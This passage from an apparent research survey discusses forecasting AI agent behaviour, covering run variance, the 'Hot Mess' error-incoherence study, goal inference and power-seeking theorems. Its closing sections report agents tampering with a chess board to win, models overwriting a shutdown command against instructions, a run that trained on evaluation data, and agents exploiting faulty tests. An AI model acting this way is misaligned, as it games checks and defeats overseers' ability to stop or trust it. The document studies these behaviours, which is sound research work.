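The steps of a real run are rarely independent. A forecaster with 95% accuracy per step misses an average of one step in every 20-step run. If one run in five has five misses and the rest have none, the forecast is exactly right for 80% of runs. Loops can cause such clusters, because an agent that repeats an unexpected click adds a miss with each repeat.

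An early choice can also determine most of what follows. Suppose an agent corrects the date calculation in 70% of runs and replaces it with a library function in the other 30%, and the two methods have no steps in common. If the agent always carries out each method in the same way, a forecaster who always predicts the first method will get 70% of steps and 70% of complete runs right. If each step instead had an independent 70% chance of being predicted correctly, the forecaster would get only 0.08% of 20-step runs completely right.

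Mistakes can make later mistakes more likely. *Re²* (2026) cut off incorrect answers partway through and had language models continue them. The more of the incorrect answer the models were given, the further their accuracy fell below what they achieved from scratch. The models reasoned in writing, without tools, and an agent that receives an error message may recover more easily.

The order of subgoals can stay predictable because agents recover from small detours, such as opening the wrong file first. A forecast of whether an agent will reach a subgoal adds up the probabilities of all the paths that lead there, so it can be nearly certain even when each path is unlikely.

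Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 short tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input. Between pairs of runs, the sequence of tools used had an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical. The details given to the tools, such as search phrases and dates, had an average overlap of 0.69.

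The scoring exaggerates this gap, because the overlap in details is zero whenever two runs use different tools at the same step. Both measures were lower for vague requests, at 0.79 for tools and 0.52 for details. Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences came in the first two steps. But even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, so there were few later steps where runs could diverge.

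### How much coding agents vary

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models on 500 SWE-bench tasks, ten times for each combination of two harnesses and two temperature settings, for 60,000 runs in total. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten attempts at the benchmark, depending on the model, harness and temperature.

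Results vary much more on individual tasks than in those totals. The table compares one of the agents, DeepSWE-preview, with two imaginary agents that have the same average success rate.

| Agent | One attempt | At least once in five attempts | All five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Same chance of success on every task | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Same result every time | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |

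DeepSWE-preview falls between the two. In five attempts, it would get mixed results on about 37% of tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a similar split for GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen because its results were likely to vary. Over five runs, it always passed 15 of 32 test scenarios, always failed one and had mixed results on the other 16. A forecaster could use repeated runs to learn which tasks are uncertain instead of lowering confidence equally on all of them.

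Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model always choose the most likely token, but runs can still differ because small rounding differences in the servers' calculations can change which token ranks highest. For DeepSWE-preview, the first difference between two runs typically came at token 5 at its usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. In *WatchPoint* (2026), between 11.5% and 12.7% of web-development tasks changed from pass to fail, or the reverse, when two models repeated them at temperature 0.

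Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class called Paginator. The first 93 tokens were identical, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first agent searched a single file and later put the new method in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

The researchers attribute the different outcomes to that early difference, but one pair of runs cannot establish this because later random choices could also have mattered. Restarting the agent many times from each of the two searches would test this better. A forecast that the agent would find the class and then edit it would have been correct for both runs.

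#### Many repetitions of one task

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied a single task in much more depth. Agents had to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. The researchers ran six combinations of harness and open-weight model 52 times each, then scored the finished programs on flights the agents had not seen. Scores from runs of the same combination typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which was larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' average scores. With only three runs of each, the weaker of two combinations came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

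Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on using data, for example by training on a file meant only for evaluation. These ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. A forecaster who predicted that every run would follow the rules would have been right 97% of the time but missed the runs a supervisor most needed to know about.

Some newer models' overall scores vary less between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5's score on a web-development benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.004 across three runs, compared with about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. An agent can also get similar total scores while taking different steps, or even while succeeding on different tasks.

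### The Hot Mess study

Variation also matters for safety. An AI system that fails the same way every time may be pursuing the wrong goal, while one that fails differently each time may have no stable goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) called the second kind of failure a "hot mess" and suggested that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. His evidence was a small survey in which one group ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence.

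Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on language models. They divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average result, and variance is the spread of individual results around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over a set of questions:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

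For example, suppose a coding agent passes a unit test in a fraction p of its runs. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The table gives two cases with 30 runs each.

| Runs that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 6 of 30 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.2 |

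The agent's results vary equally in the two cases, but error-incoherence is four times higher in the first. For a single test, error-incoherence is the pass rate.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included graduate-level science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, SWE-bench coding tasks and safety questions, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, they used a cross-entropy version of the split.

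Each question was answered at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the worked examples in the prompt also varied, so some of the variance comes from different prompts rather than chance. A forecaster who could see the prompt might be able to predict that part.

#### Longer runs

Error-incoherence was higher in groups of questions that a model reasoned about for longer, and it also rose with the number of actions on SWE-bench. For safety questions without fixed options, the researchers converted the answers into lists of numbers representing their meaning and measured the spread, which also tended to increase with longer reasoning.

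Models tend to reason for longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared runs of the same task. They split the answers to each GPQA question at the median reasoning length, and split SWE-bench runs by number of actions. On both benchmarks, the longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar in the two halves.

#### Larger models

To test the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues sorted MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. They had lower error-incoherence than smaller models on the easy questions and higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise with model size on the hardest questions.

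The calculation assumes that the answer key is always right. If a key is wrong, a model that consistently gives the correct answer appears biased. This could affect the results for large models on easy questions, where they make few real errors.

In a more controlled experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was

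f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where x is a position in four dimensions, b is the lowest point and A sets how steep the function is in each direction. The networks had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Each was trained on an optimiser's steps, then had to take 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

Bias fell faster than variance as the networks got larger, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they could follow it reliably over many steps. However, the networks always produced the most likely token, so the variance seems to come from the different starting points. The result is therefore weak evidence about variation between runs of the same task.

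#### Averaging several answers

Averaging several answers to the same question reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. With E answers in a group, the variance fell to about 1/E of its original size, as expected from theory. If bias² and variance start out equal, averaging eight answers lowers error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, from 50% to 11%.

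An agent often cannot use voting because it cannot undo its actions. Voting worked in the Tower of Hanoi, where the harness could collect several answers before making a move, but it failed when a model made the same mistake on most attempts.

Reasoning may make such repeated mistakes more common. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, asked two Qwen3 models the same questions with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on one set of maths problems, the probability of a match rose from 30% to 49%.

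This does not contradict the finding about longer reasoning, because Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning. The models also made fewer errors when they reasoned, and voting removed about the same share of errors on the maths problems with or without reasoning. But the result shows that reasoning does not always make a model's mistakes more varied.

### Does variation mean that an agent has no goal?

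The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that error-incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. For example, a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. Bias can also come from a lack of ability rather than a different goal, as with the smallest networks in the optimiser experiment.

It can also be a mistake to infer from variation between runs that an agent's goal has changed. An agent that tries to fix the same bug in every run and succeeds half the time would have an error-incoherence of 0.5 on the test for that bug. An agent trying to steal passwords in every run could likewise take a different route each time.

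A member of the team replied under the post that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and that the study measured only whether errors were consistent across samples. Hägele and colleagues now call the measure "error incoherence" in their summary. They also acknowledge that it requires a well-defined correct result, which limits what it can show about open-ended or hidden goals.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, note that a coherent model's answers might also vary because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference between the options. They wrote 175 questions designed to avoid both problems, asked each model every question 20 times, and had another model group the answers into incompatible positions.

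The 16 standard models tested included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. On average, a model's answers to a question varied about as much as if they were split evenly among 1.06 positions, where 1 would mean no variation. All 20 of a model's answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of questions, depending on the model. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code was much less consistent, at about 2.4 positions.

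These results suggest that clear questions remove much of the variation in recent models' answers. But the models had no tools, and most had reasoning switched off, so the results do not show how consistent the models would be over a long task.

### Is length a sign of difficulty?

Comparing runs of the same question controls for question difficulty, but it does not show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. For some questions, a short argument may be able to support only one answer, while a long argument could support several. Errors can also make a run longer, since an agent whose first fix fails has to try another.

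The experiments with reasoning budgets are a better test of whether longer reasoning causes inconsistent errors, because the researchers chose how much reasoning to allow. Larger budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, so extra length alone does not seem to make errors less consistent. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget may help models correct their mistakes.

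A forecaster can use the pattern without knowing its cause. If an agent has already taken more actions than it usually does on a task, the forecaster should be less confident about how the run will end.

### A larger share of a smaller error

Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even as the model becomes more consistent. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20, while a larger one has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.08. The larger model's variance is less than half the small model's, but it makes up 80% of the error instead of 40%.

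Hägele and colleagues deliberately measured incoherence as variance's share of error, to separate the type of error from how often it occurs. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives an extreme example in which bias and variance are both tiny, but variance is much larger than bias. The model would score as highly incoherent despite making almost no errors. Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the 2026 study, replied that this would still be a much better position, because any unintended goal would not be consistent across runs.

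Graham and colleagues argue that the measure does not fully separate them. They used the study's code to score made-up sets of nine answers to a question with three options. The last column of the table gives the result with the Brier score, a squared-error version that Hägele and colleagues also used.

| Correct answers | First wrong option | Second wrong option | Error-incoherence | Brier version |
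|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets a higher incoherence score than one that picks answers uniformly at random. The Brier version is less extreme but ranks the four cases in the same order.

This could explain why error-incoherence rose with model size on hard questions. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions using four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagreed. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The same happened on GPQA.

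The objection weakens the finding about longer runs less. Models were less accurate on questions they reasoned about for longer. Lower accuracy usually reduces error-incoherence, but on these questions error-incoherence rose. Graham and colleagues did not repeat that comparison with their other measures.

How often a model's answers change between runs matters more to a forecaster than what share of its error comes from those changes. If two runs of a large model agree more often than two runs of a small one, the large model's answers are usually easier to predict, even if nearly all its remaining errors come from chance.

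## Predictions when the agent's goal is uncertain or the situation is new

Task analysis works backwards from a goal, so it gives no steps until someone supplies one. An analyst who is unsure of the goal can make a forecast for each possibility and average them:

P(a | s) = Σ_g P(g) P(a | s, g)

P(g) is the probability that the agent has goal g, and P(a | s, g) is the probability that an agent with that goal takes action a in state s. The analyst can estimate P(g) from the agent's past behaviour or training, or can look for steps that most goals would require.

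### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Inverse planning infers a goal from actions by assuming that the agent chose them to achieve something. By Bayes' rule,

P(g | actions) is proportional to P(actions | g) × P(g)

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that the coding agent's goal is to fix the delivery-date bug, and a 10% chance that its goal is only to make the tests pass. The table gives made-up probabilities for two actions.

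| Action | If the goal is to fix the bug | If the goal is to pass the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the failing test | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Then edits the test | 0.01 | 0.4 |

Reading the test makes sense under either goal, so the probability that the agent wants to fix the bug only falls from 90% to 88%. If the agent then edits the test, the probability falls to 16%. The agent's behaviour is informative only where the goals would lead to different actions, which may happen late in a run or not at all.

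The analyst also needs a rule for how goals lead to actions. Many methods use the Boltzmann rule, which treats mistakes as random. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that people's mistakes are often systematic, and that repeated mistakes can mislead the inference. For example, a desktop agent stuck in a loop might click on the wrong folder three times. If each click is ten times likelier for an agent that wants that folder, counting each click as separate evidence multiplies the odds that the agent wants it by 1,000, even though the clicks are one mistake repeated. Some researchers avoid this by estimating specific weaknesses, such as short-sighted planning, together with the goal.

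### One behaviour, opposite goals

Estimating an agent's goal and its weaknesses together raises a deeper problem, because different combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use "planner" to mean whatever turns a goal into actions, including the agent's biases and limits. They show that any behaviour is compatible with any goal, given a suitable planner. For example, an agent that walks straight to a key may want the key and plan well, or it may want to avoid the key and always choose the worst action for doing so.

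Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a goal. By this measure, some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

| Planner | Goal |
|---|---|
| Ignores the goal and always behaves as observed | None |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | A reward of 1 for every action the agent actually takes |
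| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | A penalty of 1 for every action the agent actually takes |

Any explanation that reproduces the behaviour has to contain a description of it, and these three add almost nothing else. A realistic explanation also has to describe the agent's biases, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Reversing both the planner and the goal, as with the agent that wants to avoid the key, also adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

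Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are simple, assuming a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex, and support this with qualitative arguments.

They focused mainly on AI systems that try to learn what people want, and assumed that the observer already knew what the person would do in every situation. A forecaster has seen only some situations. An explanation that merely records past behaviour doesn't predict behaviour in new situations, so a forecaster can reject it.

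It can be hard to tell from an agent's past behaviour which of two opposite goals it has. For example, an agent that often fails to fix bugs could be a poor programmer or a skilled saboteur. These explanations lead to opposite predictions about how a more skilled version would behave.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to make assumptions about the goal or the planner that do not come from the behaviour itself. An analyst could measure an AI agent's skill on tasks with a stated goal, as Everitt and colleagues did with blocks, and assume that it plans equally well on other tasks. This works only if the agent was pursuing the stated goal during the measurement.

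### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

An analyst who has a candidate goal can test how useful it is for prediction. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure called maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It is the improvement over random guessing from the best forecast based on that goal:

MEG = max_β E Σ_t [log₂ q_β(a_t | s_t) − log₂(1/n)]

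n is the number of available actions, E is the average over the agent's runs, and q_β is the forecast for an agent that pursues the goal with competence β. For a single decision, q_β is the Boltzmann rule; for longer tasks, it is a version of that rule that spreads probability over whole paths. The calculation covers every value of β, so an agent can count as goal-directed without being optimal.

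In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best forecast gives that move a probability of 0.8 and has an average surprise of 0.72 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. MEG is therefore 0.28 bits, or 0.19 in the natural-logarithm units the researchers use. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would have a MEG of 1 bit.

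A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 1 bit, because β can be negative. MEG measures how strongly the mouse's behaviour depends on the cheese, whether the mouse seeks it or avoids it.

The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so scores from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable. In the key-and-door puzzle, random guessing loses 2 bits on each of the five moves, or 10 bits in total. An agent that always takes the same shortest path would score 8.4 bits, because even the best forecast has to split its probability among three equally short paths.

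If the goal is unknown, the analyst can search a set of possible goals and use the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a small grid with a cliff, where wind sometimes blew the agent off course. The score fell for both the true goal and the best-fitting goal as they made the agent's actions more random.

They then enlarged the target area from one square to as many as four in each direction, which made the task easier. The score for the true goal fell, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its moves better than the true goal did. But if something blocked those squares, a forecaster using the narrower goal would not expect the agent to go to the other target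 squares.

The set of possible goals must also exclude goals defined by the agent's own actions. Otherwise, any agent that always acts the same way in the same state would get a perfect score for the goal "do exactly what I did". For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very useful. Calculating the score also requires running different policies in the environment, which may be impractical for large tasks.

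### What past behaviour can rule out

An analyst who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation, because that also depends on what the agent expects each action to achieve. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much an agent's past behaviour narrows down what it might do in such a situation.

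An agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one of its possible decisions. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The basic result makes the following assumptions:

- The agent has an internal model of cause and effect, and takes the action with the highest expected utility according to that model.
- The model correctly predicts the results of every action in the original environment.
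- The observer knows the utility and has data on the results of every action there.
- The agent and the observer both know what has changed.

Bellot and colleagues describe an AI system that chooses between two treatments. It has learned their effects exactly and aims for as many recoveries as possible. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a drug that brings their blood pressure into the healthy range. In the original data, 40% of patients already had healthy blood pressure.

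| Share of all patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy blood pressure, recovered | 40% | 20% |
| Healthy blood pressure, did not recover | 0% | 20% |
| Unhealthy blood pressure | 60% | 60% |
| Possible recovery rate when everyone takes the drug | 40–100% | 20–80% |

Treatment A looks better because everyone with healthy blood pressure recovered on it, compared with half on treatment B. But the data do not show how the other 60% would respond to each treatment once the drug had corrected their blood pressure. All of them might recover, or none might, which gives the ranges in the last row.

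The ranges overlap, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues describe two internal models that both fit all the data. In one, treatment A would cure 80% of the new patients and B would cure 20%. In the other, A would cure 40% and B 80%. The observer cannot tell from the system's behaviour which model it has learned.

In general, when a change sets some variable to the value z, the observer can rule out decision d* if another decision d satisfies

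P_d(z) E_d[Y | z] > P_d*(z) E_d*[Y | z] + 1 − P_d*(z)

Y is the utility, from 0 to 1. P_d(z) is how often the variable already had the value z under decision d, and E_d[Y | z] is the average utility in those cases. The left side is the worst possible result for d, and the right side is the best possible result for d*. This version applies when the agent has no other information about the individual case.

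In the treatment example, the left side is 0.4 for treatment A and the right side is 0.8 for treatment B, so the test fails by 0.4. If 90% of the original patients had healthy blood pressure, and the recovery rates among them were the same, A would cure at least 90% of the new patients and B at most 55%. The observer could then rule out B, which would make the system strongly predictable because there are only two options. This works whenever more than two thirds of the original patients had healthy blood pressure. The more often the agent has already met the new condition, the easier it is to predict.

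Weaker assumptions make the bounds less informative. The table shows the lowest possible advantage of each treatment over the other. An observer can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's lowest possible advantage is above 0. A value of −1 means that the data give no information.

| Assumption | A over B | B over A |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's model is exactly right in the original environment | −0.40 | −0.80 |
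| Its probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a substitute goal that is met in at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It pursues a goal with an unknown relationship to recovery | −1 | −1 |

If the observer and the agent know that something has changed but not how, no amount of past behaviour can rule out any decision. Data from several environments and knowledge of which variables affect which others can each narrow the range of possible decisions.

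These results limit what can be guaranteed about the system's decisions, and guarantees matter most when one of those decisions would be dangerous. An ordinary forecast can be more specific if it makes further assumptions. For example, a doctor might reasonably think that patients on the drug will respond like those whose blood pressure was already healthy, and predict that the system will choose treatment A. The bounds show that this prediction depends on an assumption about the system's internal model that its past behaviour cannot confirm.

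### Predicting goals from training

An agent's training also provides information about its goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether they could predict what agents would pursue in new situations from the order and content of the agents' training. Their experiments are early work in developmental cognitive interpretability, a research programme that aims to model how goals and similar traits form during training.

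Brown and Young trained 298 agents, which were small neural networks that saw an 8×8 maze as an image. Each agent learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, and some then had a second stage of training with a different object. The 12 training objects combined three colours with four shapes. Some mazes also contained an extra object that had no effect on the reward.

They then gave each agent mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They added a new colour and two new shapes, bringing the total to 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent attempted every pair 100 times.

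Although training did not reward any particular choice between two such objects, one score for each of the 24 objects summarised most of an agent's choices. Brown and Young estimated the scores from three quarters of the pairs. Among the remaining pairs, excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of cases.

#### What the agents learned to pursue

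Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Agents kept pursuing features of their first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new feature.

Brown and Young's latent policy gradient method simulates these effects with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of the numbers for its colour and shape. Training on an object raises both numbers equally until their sum reaches a target. The table shows an example with a target of 4.

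| Stage | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on a red diamond | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After further training on a red cross | 3 | 2 | 1 |

When the second stage begins, the red cross already has a value of 2 because it is red, so the agent needs to learn little about crosses. The model predicts that the agent will prefer a blue diamond to a blue cross, even though it trained on a cross most recently. Under the Boltzmann rule, it would choose the diamond 73% of the time, excluding runs in which it reaches neither. An agent trained only on the red cross would prefer the blue cross.

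The full method also allows for agents learning some features faster than others, and for training on one feature changing the value of another. Brown and Young estimated its 57 settings from the choices of trained agents, then used them for every training sequence.

#### How accurate the predictions were

Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training sequences and predicted the choices of the agents trained on them, knowing only how each agent was trained. The table gives the average extra surprise, in bits per choice, over that of a forecaster who knew how often the agent made each choice.

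| Forecast | New training sequences | Settings estimated from one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradient | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Same method, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Same method, using only the last stage | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The method therefore removed more than half of the extra surprise. Scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices still left 0.13 bits of it, so the method achieved about three quarters of the improvement available to this kind of model. Brown and Young also report that the method predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, but they measured this on the same data they used to estimate the settings.

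Predictions made without the first stage were clearly worse, but the order of the two stages made little difference. An analyst who knew only what an agent trained on last would miss much of what it had learned to pursue.

The new sequences recombined familiar colours and shapes, and all the agents had the same architecture and learning algorithm. The method was also untested on language models when researchers set out the wider programme in 2026. A language model's training covers a vast range of text and tasks, so its features are harder to list than four colours and six shapes.

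### Steps that serve many goals

An analyst can predict a step without knowing the agent's goal when almost every goal requires that step. In the delivery-date example, the agent needs access to the code whether it wants to fix the bug, pass the tests or insert a fault. Such a step is an instrumental subgoal, meaning the agent pursues it because it helps with something else.

Some researchers expect capable AI agents to share a few instrumental subgoals, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping their goals unchanged. Staying in operation, for example, is useful for many goals because an agent can't do much towards any goal once someone has switched it off. The claim that many different goals lead to the same subgoals is called instrumental convergence.

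*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of this for Markov decision processes. For example, an agent can go left, which switches it off permanently, or go right into a hall that leads to room A, B or C, where it will stay. Its goal is a ranking of the four possible endings.

Suppose an agent can either be switched off or go right and choose one of three rooms. There are 24 ways to rank these four endings. Being switched off comes first in six of them and a room comes first in the other 18, so going right is the best choice for 75% of rankings. An analyst who thought all the rankings were equally likely would predict "right" with a probability of 0.75, but could not predict which room the agent would choose.

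The theorem applies the same counting to more complicated environments. Suppose the long-run outcomes available after one action include a copy of all those available after another, plus at least one more. Across all the ways of assigning a given set of rewards to states, at least as many favour the action with more options as favour the other. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to avoid the ghosts, because being caught ends the game and rules out every other outcome.

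Turner and colleagues define power as the average value an agent could achieve over many possible goals. If the value of each ending is a random number between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 0.5 and the hall has a power of 0.75. An action is power-seeking if it leads to a state with more power.

This result applies to agents that care about the long run. An agent that considered only the next state would be equally likely to prefer being switched off or being in the hall. The action that leads to more power can also be the worse choice for most goals. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, one action leads to more power than the other (0.75 versus 0.67) but is best for only a third of goals, because for most goals it is a detour.

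### Do the theorems predict real agents?

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained agents are rarely optimal in complicated environments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument to agents that are not optimal. The extended argument requires only that changing some input, such as the goal, can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. Many decision-making methods meet this condition, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

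The extension still relies on counting goals, but developers do not choose goals at random. If they train the agent in the example to accept being switched off, its goal may well be one of the six that rank that ending highest, so the analyst should then predict that it will go left. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about designers, but add that it may be hard to specify a goal that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

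In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses decision trees to examine the idea that power is useful for most goals. He treats goals as random, with no outcome more likely than another to be valuable, and finds some truth in the idea. But he also proves that an analyst cannot rank every pair of options by power without knowing something about the agent's goal.

The ranking of an agent's options can depend on the distribution of goals. For example, suppose an agent can either choose freely between rooms A and B, or take a gamble with a 60% chance of choosing freely among rooms A to D and a 40% chance of having to go to C.

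| Possible goals | Average value of choosing A or B | Average value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| One random room is worth 1, the others 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| One random room is worth 0, the others 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The rooms are treated alike in both rows, but a different option has more power in each. An agent that must find one rare good outcome does better with the gamble, while an agent that only has to avoid one bad outcome does better with the safe choice.

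Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense because an option that lets an agent choose any outcome is at least as good as any other option, whatever the agent's goal is. Few agents working on ordinary tasks have such an option.

Tarsney also describes objections from other philosophers. Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not think power is one of them. Thorstad argues that the existing theorems do not strongly support concerns about catastrophe. Tarsney notes that earlier theorems make specific assumptions about an agent's rewards or environment, so they offer only limited support for a claim about a wide range of goals and situations.

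### Tests on language models

Researchers have looked for such subgoals in language models, often by testing whether a model avoids human control or wins by cheating. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two of these experiments. In one, agents playing chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, occasionally changed the board position in their own favour, especially when they were told in their instructions that they could not win by normal play.

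The other experiment gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through to shut down. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when they had explicit instructions not to.

An analyst could have predicted both behaviours from the stated task. An agent whose goal is to win has to change the board if it cannot win with legal moves, and one whose goal is to finish every problem has to keep running. As with coding agents that exploit faulty tests, the forecast depends on how much weight the agent gives the task relative to its other instructions. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about the agent's goal rather than the steps that would serve it.

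Neither experiment directly tests instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with many different goals will adopt the same subgoal. A direct test would give agents a wide range of tasks and measure how often they interfered with a shutdown command in each. It should include cases where an agent pursuing only the task would have no reason to interfere, such as a shutdown that comes after the last maths problem.

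If the agent still interfered, it might have a separate goal of staying on, or it might be acting out of habit, as the grid-world agent may have been when it picked up useless keys.
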